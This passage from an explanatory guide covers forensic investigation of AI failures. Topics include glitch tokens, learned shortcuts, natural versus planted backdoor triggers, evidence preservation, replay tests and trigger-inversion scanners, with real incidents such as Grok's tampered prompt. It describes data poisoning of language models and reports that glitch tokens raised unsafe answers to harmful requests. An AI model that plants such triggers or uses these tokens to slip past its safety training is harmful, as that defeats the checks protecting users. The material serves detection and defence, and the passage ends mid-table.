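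An investigator without access to the weights can still ask a model to repeat suspicious strings. Land and Bartolo did this with commercial models and found that all the OpenAI models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens they had identified in open models with the same vocabulary. Some models wrote a different string and then could not tell it apart from the original. The method can also reveal which model another was built from. One of Mistral's commercial models could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which supported earlier indications that Mistral had built it from a Llama 2 model.

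### Detection, repair and current models

Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested for more kinds of failure by asking models to spell each token and count its characters as well as repeat it. They studied 7,895 glitch tokens and built a detector that looks for clusters of similar embeddings. *GlitchProber* (2024) instead looks for abnormal activity inside the network while it processes a token, and tries to repair the output by pushing that activity back toward normal levels.

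Counts of glitch tokens from different tests are hard to compare. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B to repeat each token once and counted every wrong answer as a glitch. They found 4,743, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 20 in a model with the same vocabulary. Many of the additional tokens may be ones the model can produce but sometimes gets wrong.

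Recent models still have this problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten open models could repeat, spell and give the length of every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent Chinese model, had the lowest failure rate, at 11.86% of its vocabulary. These rates are high partly because language models process tokens instead of letters, so they can miscount the characters in familiar words too. Between 15% and 29% of each model's failures were on the length question alone. Newer versions of a model can still do better on the same test. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 glitch tokens in one version of a Mistral model and 1,020 in a later one. They attribute the drop to more training data with wider coverage.

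Some glitch tokens cause fluent mistakes that a user could easily miss. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library. Without the space, the tokenizer turned the name into a single glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts. The team also sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and used them in copying tasks, programming identifiers and questions about named things. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens.

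Tang and colleagues repair these errors by changing how the tokenizer splits the text. For each glitch token, their software looks for well-trained tokens that spell the same characters and substitutes them before the text reaches the model. This fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average and did not change how normal tokens were handled. A cruder repair, deleting the merging rule that creates the glitch token, did more harm than good. For example, removing the fragment "rastructure" from Qwen3.8-27B also prevented the tokenizer from forming the common word "Infrastructure".

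Investigators can also use the substitution as a test, because it changes the tokens without changing the text. If the misbehavior stops, it depends on a particular vocabulary entry. But a planted trigger could stop working too, since the model would have learned it from text split in the usual way. The token's embedding is better evidence, because planting a trigger through poisoned documents also trains the tokens in it. A token that still looks unused is therefore unlikely to be a trigger planted that way.

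For Larkspur, the first step is to check how the tokenizer splits the name. If it splits into "Lark" and "spur", which are both common in ordinary text, a glitch token is an unlikely explanation. Any rare token is still worth noting, because it can set off a scanner that looks for planted backdoors in the weights.

### Familiar tokens in an unfamiliar arrangement

An input can be rare even when every token in it is common. In July 2026, users noticed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave bizarre replies to a message containing only the words "see the below" followed by a dash. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum post, describes replies that included stories, poor mathematical proofs and invented conversations. Its author and some of the Reddit users mentioned in *What Claude Saw Below* at first thought the model was showing other people's prompts. The post's author later decided that Opus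 5 was treating the message as an unfinished document and continuing it, as a language model does before developers train it to be an assistant.

*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) tested a related trigger with almost 1,400 requests. A message of three hyphens, which marks a dividing line in a common text format, got replies averaging 1,326 tokens, compared with 34 for "hi". Two hyphens, which mean nothing in that format, had no such effect. When a message ended with the word "post" in the header of an unfinished web page, replies began with "_id" or "_title", completing the labels "post_id" and "post_title". A reply that completes the user's last word is good evidence that the model was continuing the user's text.

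Without a system prompt, the model responded to the three hyphens by inventing a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts, depending on the settings. It did so in none of 24 attempts when the blogger added a line saying that the model was chatting with a user. An investigator who tested only the finished chatbot might therefore miss a fault that a programmer sending requests directly to the model would see often.

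One of the blogger's results looks much more like a planted trigger. Anthropic's service refused to answer the unfinished title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" in all 12 attempts. It refused none of 12 when the number was missing, none when "Blacksmith" replaced "Cartographer", and one when "Survey" replaced "Maintenance". Nobody has explained this, but the refusals may come from a separate safety filter, because in some replies the service counted several dozen generated tokens but returned almost none of the text.

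### Learned shortcuts

A model fails on glitch tokens because it learned too little about them. It can also fail because it relies too heavily on a pattern it did learn, known as a shortcut. The TrojAI program's final report gives the example of a model that labels buildings in aerial photographs. Many schools have soccer fields and few military bases do, so the model can learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school.

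Suppose soccer fields appear in 60% of the training images of schools and 3% of those of military bases. Seeing a field then multiplies the odds of a school over a base by 20. If everything else in a photograph favors a base by 10 to 1, a model that simply multiplies the odds will still favor a school by 2 to 1. The model can mislabel a base that has a soccer field even if it is perfectly accurate about its training data. Reese and colleagues point out that an adversary could build a soccer field to hide a base from such a model.

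Reese and colleagues developed a score for finding shortcuts of this kind. They choose one true class, such as military facilities, and one attribute that should not affect the answer, such as the hour when a satellite took the picture. They then compare the model's error rate on images with the attribute and images without it:

S = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

Here p is the error rate on the n images with the attribute, p′ is the error rate on the n′ images without it, and p* is the error rate on both groups combined. The denominator is the sampling error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. A score above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual if the attribute made no difference.

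For example, suppose a model mislabels 200 of 1,000 images with an attribute and 1,600 of 4,000 without it. The error rates are 20% and 40%, and the score is −11.8. With a tenth as many images and the same error rates, the score is only −3.7. A large score therefore shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the difference is large.

The team applied the score to a model that sorted satellite images into about 60 categories with 67% accuracy. They tried time windows starting at every hour of the day and lasting from 1 to 12 hours, and kept the one with the score furthest from zero. For military facilities, this was 8:00 to 9:00, with a score of −14.3. A negative score means fewer errors inside the window, so the model was worse at recognizing these facilities in pictures from the rest of the day, and an adversary could exploit that.

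Choosing the largest of 288 scores, one for each combination of starting hour and length, inflates the result. If the hour had no effect, the largest of 288 independent scores would typically be about 3, and somewhat less here because the windows overlap, so the search alone cannot explain −14.3. Repeated photographs of the same facilities could inflate the score further, since the formula treats every image as independent.

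More seriously, the hour may not have caused the difference. The score measures a causal effect only if the attribute is independent of the other attributes. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and describe their analysis as exploratory. They also found a score of −15.5 for military facilities in map zones 36 to 40, which lie between 30 and 60 degrees east and include much of the Middle East. If the image records use universal time, 8:00 to 9:00 is late morning in most of those zones, when many imaging satellites pass over. The two scores may then reflect one regional pattern, such as desert bases that are easy to recognize.

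### Natural triggers in downloaded models

To find out how common natural triggers are, a team led from Purdue University searched for them in models downloaded from well-known public sources. The study has two versions. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported 315 "natural backdoors", and *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reported 315 "inherent backdoors". Both versions use the same examples and the same random seed to select models, so they do not independently confirm each other. The 2022 summary gives the number of models as 56, but the counts in both versions' method descriptions add up to 54.

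Tao and colleagues used optimization to search 40 image classifiers and 14 language classifiers for natural triggers, with 20 known kinds of planted backdoor as templates. A trigger had to make the model give a chosen wrong answer on most of the intended inputs without changing how a person would classify them. It also could not be larger than the planted trigger it was modeled on. The team found at least one natural trigger in each of the 54 models.

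Some of these triggers were as effective as planted ones. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the image classifier VGG16 give the same wrong label to 93.82% of 50,000 test images. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" turned positive labels negative, with a reported success rate of 90% on two collections of reviews.

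The total of 315 does not measure how often users run into such faults. Tao and colleagues deliberately searched for the triggers, and nobody is likely to produce the VGG16 patch by chance, although a reviewer could easily write "tomatoes". The total also depends on how many kinds of trigger and how many wrong answers the team tried. Some of the successes are unsurprising. One kind of trigger replaced half of a picture with part of another and worked 99.95% of the time on a set of small-image classifiers, but it is understandable for a classifier to label such a picture by the inserted part.

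The form of a trigger can be a clue to whether someone planted it. Planted backdoors can respond to a slight warping of the lines in an image, but the natural versions of this trigger worked only 31.50% of the time on the same classifiers. Tao and colleagues think this is because such warping does not occur in the real world. A warping trigger that worked almost every time would therefore be stronger evidence of planting than a colored patch with the same success rate.

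Tao and colleagues trace most natural triggers to the training data. They trained three classifiers, each on a random 80% of the same dataset, and for each one searched for a patch that would cause the same mistake. All three patches were mostly blue, and each worked at least 80% of the time on the other two models. Triggers found in one set of downloaded models also tended to work on models with different designs that were trained on the same data.

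This suggests testing a suspicious model's trigger on models that other people trained independently on the same public dataset. If the trigger works on those too, someone probably didn't plant it in this particular copy. An attacker could still have poisoned the dataset, which would have affected all of the models.

### Garbled output and consistent errors

The type of faulty output gives some evidence about its cause. The most severely under-trained tokens tend to produce obviously broken output. When Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to repeat "ennettuna", it wrote "abcabcabcabc", and it gave the length of "Kapunoang" as 3. An attacker would gain little from planting most such errors. Gibberish does not rule out an attack, though. Souly and colleagues planted gibberish as their payload with 250 documents, and someone might use it to make a service fail on demand.

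Claude Opus 5 gave fluent but inconsistent replies to three hyphens. Across ten identical requests, its replies ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens, covered unrelated subjects and used several languages. An attacker usually wants a particular result, so this variation suggests that the model failed to identify what the user wanted.

Glitch tokens can also have effects useful to an attacker. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model and received unsafe answers to 23.4%. When they replaced the glitch tokens with equivalent sequences of normal ones, the rate fell to 6.1%. The text was the same in both cases, so the glitch tokens themselves seem to have weakened the effect of the models' safety training. Someone who saw only the unsafe answers could easily suspect a planted trigger that switches off refusals.

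Shortcuts and other natural triggers in classifiers are the accidental failures that most resemble planted backdoors, because they repeatedly cause the same wrong answer. Success rate does not reliably distinguish the two. Reese and colleagues searched for small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers fail, and excluded those that reproduced a planted trigger. None of the remaining patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. But the natural patch in VGG16 reached 93.82% on a different task, so a cutoff that works for one set of models can fail for another.

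The Larkspur flaw looks more like a shortcut than a glitch token. The assistant writes working code with the same security hole each time, but if the name were badly under-trained, the assistant would more likely misspell it or confuse it with something else. The company can easily check this by asking the assistant to repeat the name, spell it and use it in code unrelated to databases. If the assistant succeeds at all three, an association between the name and the flaw becomes the more likely explanation.

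## Preserving evidence and ruling out causes outside the model

Even if flawed code reliably appears when a request mentions Larkspur, the cause may be outside the model. The system prompt might mention the project, a retrieved file might contain the flaw, or a faulty server might have handled the requests about Larkspur. The company can test these possibilities by replay, which means sending the same input again and then changing one part of the system at a time. To do that, it needs a copy of the input and a record of the system's setup.

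### What to save first

The engineer typed only a small part of what the model read. The software added the system prompt, earlier messages and retrieved files, and this full context is the most important thing to save. The investigator also needs the answer, the time, the results of any tool calls, the versions of the model and the assistant software, and the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities.

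The setting for how long a model reasons before it answers can also affect its behavior. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default for this setting in Claude Code, its coding assistant, and users began to report that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes this change and two others, none of which altered the model's weights.

Investigators of ordinary computer crime first collect the evidence that will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule, known as the order of volatility, to AI systems.

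| Order | Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's internal activity in the processor's memory | May vanish within a request or before the next one |
| 2 | The assembled context | Usually vanishes with the request unless the software logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Recoverable only if capture was already running |
| 4 | Working memory of the host computer and agent software | Recoverable in principle, with few suitable tools |
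| 5 | Server logs | Usually recoverable if logging was on |
| 6 | The store of documents for retrieval | Recoverable, but changes as people edit it |
| 7 | Saved agent memory and records of tool calls | Often available, but not always |
| 8 | Weights and saved training checkpoints | Stable for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | The most stable, but usually only the developer has it |

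The most durable evidence is often the most useful for explaining a failure, but also the hardest for the affected company to get. The company can get much of the short-lived evidence only if it was recording before the failure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can get, even if the weights or training data would be more informative.

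A rare trigger makes this easier than a one-time accident would, because the Larkspur reviewer can turn on full logging and provoke the flaw again, as long as nobody has changed the system. An engineer who deletes the suspicious files from the document store as a precaution may destroy the best evidence. It is safer to copy the store first and record a cryptographic hash of the copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files.

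Saved logs can also help people outside the provider. During the complaints about Claude Code, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing code right away. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's explanation did not confirm all her claims but closely matched the symptoms.

### What each level of access supports

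Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and describe what investigators can do in each phase with white-box, grey-box and black-box access. In their hypothetical incident, a financial firm's assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction.

The firm, which has grey-box access, compares its logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool records, and finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behavior on its own. It draws a medium-confidence conclusion about its own deployment. The provider has the weights and training data, and with high confidence links the behavior to poisoned fine-tuning examples.

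The regulator has only transcripts and the version names the provider reported, and the provider has already updated the model. The regulator studies a surrogate model that imitates the original and shows that the harmful behavior is systematic. It cannot tell whether the behavior came from the model or from the inputs, so its confidence is low.

This ranking is reasonable for a cause inside the model, but the provider still needs more than one method to support high confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call training-data attribution and weight comparison indicators, not automatic proof. For a cause outside the model, the ranking can reverse. If an old file in the company's own store caused the Larkspur flaw, the company can show this without seeing the weights, while a provider that examined only the weights would miss it. The framework has also not been tested on any collection of real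 investigations.

### When the provider changes the system

A provider can update a model, edit a system prompt or repair a filter without telling its customers. If an investigator then replays the input and the failure doesn't recur, they cannot tell whether it first happened by chance or the provider has changed something. If the failure does recur, it may have a different cause than it did originally.

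These changes can happen quickly. In May 2025, Grok began inserting "white genocide" into unrelated conversations. It stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. An outsider who started testing the next day would have had to rely on other people's screenshots.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", in which the provider issues a verifiable, timestamped record linking each output to the exact model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. A version name alone is not enough, because a provider can change the system prompt or the servers and keep the name. Without such a record, an outsider can send a fixed set of unrelated test questions alongside each replay. A marked shift in the answers suggests that something has changed,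 although some changes could leave those answers unaffected.

### Replaying the failure

The investigator first resends the saved context many times, with the same model version and settings. If the flaw normally appears in a share p of answers, the chance that n repeats will all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 14 repeats for a flaw that appears in 20% of answers, and 149 for one that appears in 2%.

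Comparing two versions of an input takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance threshold, the investigator needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version. For the rates of 19% and 27.2% that CrowdStrike measured in DeepSeek-R1, that is about 410 runs, and CrowdStrike did 250.

The investigator then changes one component and keeps the rest fixed. It helps to both remove the suspect component from the failing system, to see whether the failure depends on it, and add it to a working system, to see whether it is enough to cause the failure. Some failures need a combination of components. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100, and found that this instruction hurt coding quality in combination with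 other prompt changes.

### The system prompt

For Larkspur, the company would replace the system prompt with one neutral sentence and see whether the flaw remains. If the flaw disappears, restoring the prompt line by line should show which instruction contributes to it.

The Grok incident of May 2025 is the clearest documented case of a system prompt causing strange behavior. In a statement quoted by Platformer, xAI said someone changed Grok's instructions without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that the person bypassed xAI's review process for prompts and that the company reversed the change.

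This is good evidence, because the change xAI described matches the behavior and the problem stopped soon after it began. But xAI did not disclose who made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok's replies to users said that its instructions required it to accept the claim as real and mention it in unrelated conversations. These replies fit xAI's statement, but they are weak evidence without the prompt, because a chatbot can generate a false account of its instructions.

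xAI gave more detail about its tests after Grok's antisemitic posts in July. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the company said it had run ablations, meaning tests that remove parts of the prompt, and traced the behavior to three instructions. One told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to reinforce the views of users in the same thread, including hate speech.

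By then xAI was publishing its system prompts, but Willison could not find one of the three lines in the published history, the one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Anyone who had replayed the failure with the public prompts would have been testing a different system from the one that failed.

### Retrieved documents and tools

Two more tests can separate the effect of the project name from that of the retrieved files. The company can ask about Larkspur but supply the Foxglove files, then ask about Foxglove but supply the Larkspur files. If the flaw appears with the same files even when the name changes, the model is probably copying old code. If it appears with the same name even when the files change, retrieval is not the explanation.

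In July 2025, Grok 4 had a fault that could easily have been mistaken for a planted trigger. When a user asked "What is your surname?", it sometimes answered "MechaHitler". According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), Grok had no surname, so it searched the web for one, found a viral meme about its earlier behavior in the results, and took its answer from there.

xAI described a second fault in the same statement, and this one is harder to place. Asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said and tried to match it. Disabling the search tool would prevent this, but the tendency to look for Musk's opinion came from the model's own reasoning. A component can be necessary for a failure without being its only cause.

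An investigator can test whether the tools caused a failure by replacing the live tools with their recorded results. Every run then receives the same information, and a replay cannot send another payment or delete another file.

The software that manages a conversation also needs testing. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour of inactivity. A bug caused it to clear the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the assistant became forgetful and repeated itself. Because the trigger was inactivity, searching the prompt's wording would not have found it. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated internal changes hid the problem from its staff.

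### Filters

In late 2024, ChatGPT could not say the name "David Mayer". It would start an answer, delete everything it had written and show an error message. Willison (2024) lists five other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had complained about false statements that ChatGPT made about him.

*Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting "David Mayer"?*, a forum post, records that some users suspected a glitch token. Others guessed that the people whose names triggered the error had made legal requests for removal. The best public evidence against a glitch token was that the error occurred only in the consumer apps. A badly trained token should also have caused problems for programmers who sent requests directly to OpenAI's models, but they had no trouble with the names.

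This comparison did not isolate the filter, because the app also has its own system prompt. But the app deleted text it had already displayed, which suggested that a separate program was checking the answers. OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might withhold some information to protect people's privacy. In a later statement, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". OpenAI soon fixed the problem for David Mayer, but Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* reports that the other names still stopped the chatbot.

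A filter that blocks text probably doesn't explain Larkspur, because the assistant completes its answer and the code works. The company can still rule it out by comparing the model's raw output with what the engineer sees, if the provider will supply both.

### Serving hardware

The same weights can also give different answers on different servers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how three overlapping faults in the company's serving systems each damaged answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025.

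The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first but, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers, reached 16% at its worst. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, so one conversation could be consistently bad while another was fine.

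If the reviewer discussed Larkspur in one conversation and Foxglove in another, the name could look like the trigger for a fault that really depended on which server handled the conversation. The company should choose between the two names at random for each test and start a new conversation each time.

The second fault sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious errors in code. The fault ended when Anthropic reversed a server configuration on September 2, although its symptoms looked much like those of a glitch token.

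The third fault was in the step that selects the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under certain conditions this method dropped the most probable one. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The result also depended on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic fixed the fault by switching to an exact method.

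Comparing the models with those on other companies' cloud services helped narrow down the causes, because those services ran the same models on different systems. The second and third faults did not affect them, and the first affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service. A customer can make a similar comparison by sending the saved context to the same model through another cloud provider.

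Anthropic confirmed the third fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where it reversed the change as a precaution. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows how easily an investigation can stop too soon. On September 9, Anthropic announced that it had found and resolved two separate issues, but the postmortem eight days later described three.

### Changing the weights

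The investigator changes the model last, sending the full saved context to an earlier version and to an unrelated model from another company. If the unrelated model writes the same flaw, something in the context is probably enough to cause it. If only the suspect model does, its weights become the more likely explanation.

Comparing the model's response with other models' responses to the same prompt is necessary even when removing the system prompt has stopped the failure, because the system prompt can contain a planted trigger. In the May Grok incident, the prompt contained explicit instructions about what to say, and many other models would probably have followed them. If a prompt contained only a harmless project name and one model responded with insecure code, the name would be the trigger, but its association with insecure code would come from the model.

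The most informative single test for Larkspur is to send a request directly to the model, with no system prompt, files or tools. If the flaw is still much more common with Larkspur than with Foxglove, the company's own software cannot be the cause. The provider's servers or filters could still be the cause, and ruling them out requires running the weights elsewhere.

### Seeded propaganda or gaps in the sources

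A dispute about Russian propaganda shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a chatbot's output when it searches the web. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, alleged that the "Pravda" network was deliberately publishing false stories for chatbots to find. The network has about 150 websites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles from it in 2024.

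Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* describes a NewsGuard test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers, and it called the network's tactic "LLM grooming". The term covers both placing text in future training data and placing it where a chatbot's search tool will find it, but only the first would change a model's weights.

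Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a different conclusion. On April 22, 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four separate times each from Britain and from Switzerland, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 treated the claim as unverified, disputed or false.

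The citations depended heavily on the question. Three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none in 96 answers. Five of NewsGuard's questions produced 14 citations in 160 answers, and five questions based on obscure details in Pravda stories produced 20 in 160 answers. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects for which searches find few reliable sources. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

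This argument is weaker than it looks, because planted text should also have the most effect where it has little competition. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, which suggests that it does not target gaps in coverage. But a publisher could also try to influence chatbots through volume alone. A chatbot may use a page because there are few other sources, even if someone published the page to groom chatbots. Lawfare argues that both gaps and grooming play a role.

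The 33% and 5% figures are not directly comparable either. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting answers that repeated a claim to flag it as false. They also tested fewer chatbots, several weeks after NewsGuard's report appeared, and the companies could have changed their search tools in the meantime.

In their results, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but it never cited a Pravda site. Those answers could have come from other search results, training data or hallucination. Repeating the questions with web search turned off would help separate these causes, because any false claim that persisted could not have come from a page the chatbot had just retrieved.

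## Reconstructing triggers in image classifiers

Even when the cause lies in the weights, an investigator may not know exactly what triggers the misbehavior or whether the model has other, undiscovered triggers. Trigger inversion uses optimization to search for an input change that would act as a trigger. It needs white-box access because it uses the weights to calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers because pixel colors, unlike words, can be adjusted gradually.

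### Searching for the smallest patch

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, described a method that many later scanners build on. The user needs the model and some ordinary, correctly labeled images, but no example of the trigger. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives the colors, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). Adding the trigger to an image x produces

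x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a chosen label y, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

across the ordinary images. Here f(x′) is the model's answer, and the loss ℓ is small when the model confidently answers y. The sum of the mask values, |m|, is roughly the number of pixels that the trigger covers. Without this second term, the program could simply cover every image with a picture of the target class. The size penalty pushes it toward the smallest patch that works, and the program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch still changes more than 99% of the answers to y.

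Some patch will work for every label in any classifier, so finding one proves nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore repeat the search for each label and compare the sizes of the results. They assume that an attacker wants a small, inconspicuous trigger, so the label the attacker chose should need a much smaller patch than the others. Their measure of how unusual a size is, the anomaly index, is

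index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their median. The method treats a label as tampered with if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose the smallest patches for seven labels cover 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 98 and the median distance from it is 7. The 20-pixel patch has an index of 78 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 7.5, while the 90-pixel patch has an index of 0.8.

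Wang and colleagues tested six tampered models and their clean counterparts. Every tampered model had a label with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. In a traffic-sign model with a planted square of 16 pixels, the reconstructed trigger was in the same place and had a mask size of 14.71.

The match was much worse in two face-recognition models whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The reconstructed patches appeared in a different part of the image and were 6 to 11 times smaller than the originals, but they worked just as well. A reconstructed trigger therefore activates the backdoor but may not be the trigger the attacker used. Someone who searched the training data for images containing the reconstructed patch might find nothing.

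In a tampered model that recognized 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse also flagged 23 untouched labels along with the tampered one. Wang and colleagues did not consider this a problem in practice, because those labels were easier to attack and the same repair could fix them. But it is a problem for an investigator who wants to know which labels someone tampered with. A cutoff of 2 is also lenient for so many comparisons. If the patch sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 untouched labels would be flagged by chance. None were flagged in the clean version of this model, so the sizes evidently do not follow that curve closely.

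With only two labels, the index cannot detect a backdoor, because the median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* and also tested the method on larger networks. They trained a clean and a tampered model for each of eight combinations of network design and dataset, with a planted trigger covering 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse told the two models apart in only one combination. It flagged both models in two others and neither in the other five, even though the planted triggers worked more than 99% of the time.

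### Small triggers in clean models

A small trigger is weak evidence of tampering, as the hummingbird classifier shows. If two classes look alike, a small patch may contain everything that separates them. Liu and colleagues give an example from the second round of the TrojAI competition. One clean model recognized two invented traffic signs, both blue octagons, that differed only in the small symbol at the center. The search produced a patch resembling the second sign's symbol, and both Neural Cleanse and a related scanner, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), reported the model as tampered with.

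Planted triggers can also be large. In that round, they covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner with a low size limit would miss some of them. Raising the limit makes the scanner detect more natural triggers, and with a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

Searching for more kinds of trigger can also cause more false alarms. Tao and colleagues found 315 natural triggers in downloaded models, but when they ran existing scanners for planted backdoors on those models, the scanners detected at most 65 of them. Missing most natural triggers keeps false alarms down. A scanner that could find every known kind of planted trigger would probably find many more natural ones too.

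### Comparing the trigger with the two classes

Liu and colleagues developed EX-RAY, which examines a trigger's features instead of its size. It takes a trigger that another scanner has reconstructed and checks whether its features are the ones that normally distinguish the two classes. If they are, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural.

EX-RAY works on feature maps, the grids of numbers inside an image classifier that record where certain patterns appear in the picture. The trigger makes the model label images of one class, the victim, as another class, the target. EX-RAY picks a layer near the end of the network and first compares ordinary images of the two classes. It looks for the smallest set of feature maps that, when swapped between the two groups of images, makes the model swap their labels. The result is a mask, M₁, which gives each feature map a number from 0 (leave it alone)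 to 1 (swap it completely).

EX-RAY then makes the same comparison between victim images with and without the trigger. This gives a second mask, M₂, which describes what the trigger changes. The two masks match if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

where β is a cutoff between 0 and 1. The left side measures the overlap between the masks, and the right side is a fraction of the smaller one.

The table applies this to a made-up network with five feature maps and two blue octagonal signs. Real feature maps rarely have such clear meanings.

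| Feature map | M₁: sign A and sign B | M₂: patch like B's symbol | M₂: purple polygon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagonal outline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue surface | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Vertical stroke in symbol | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Curve in symbol | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Purple area | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The patch that resembles B's symbol overlaps with M₁ by 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, which is 93% of the smaller total. The purple polygon overlaps by 0.1, or 8%. With a cutoff of 0.5, EX-RAY would classify the patch as natural and the polygon as planted.

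The optimization can produce two masks that look different but have the same effect, so EX-RAY also uses each mask to make the other comparison's swap. If the labels still change as expected in more than 80% of cases, it treats the trigger as natural even when the overlap is small.

The labels have to change in both directions because a natural trigger can work by hiding a feature as well as by adding one. A patch might make a hummingbird look less like a hummingbird without making it look much like a junco. Copying features only from the target class to the victim class would miss such a trigger. On round 2 models with polygon triggers, a one-way version of EX-RAY produced the same 19 false alarms as the full version but found 157 planted backdoors instead of 198.

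Because EX-RAY doesn't depend on the trigger's size, it can also help with large triggers. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that makes a model label a cat as a bird when a butterfly also appears in the picture. A butterfly can fill much of an image, but its features are not the ones that distinguish birds from cats. On backdoors with large or variable triggers, EX-RAY classified 80% to 88% of models correctly, compared with 50% to 70% for three earlier scanners.

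### What the comparison removes and what it misses

Liu and colleagues ran ABS on three rounds of TrojAI models and then used EX-RAY to remove the triggers it classified as natural. Half of the models in each round were clean. The planted triggers were either colored polygons or filters that changed the look of the whole image.

| Round and trigger | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | Clean models flagged, with EX-RAY | Planted backdoors found, ABS alone | Planted backdoors found, with EX-RAY |
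|---|---|---|---|---|
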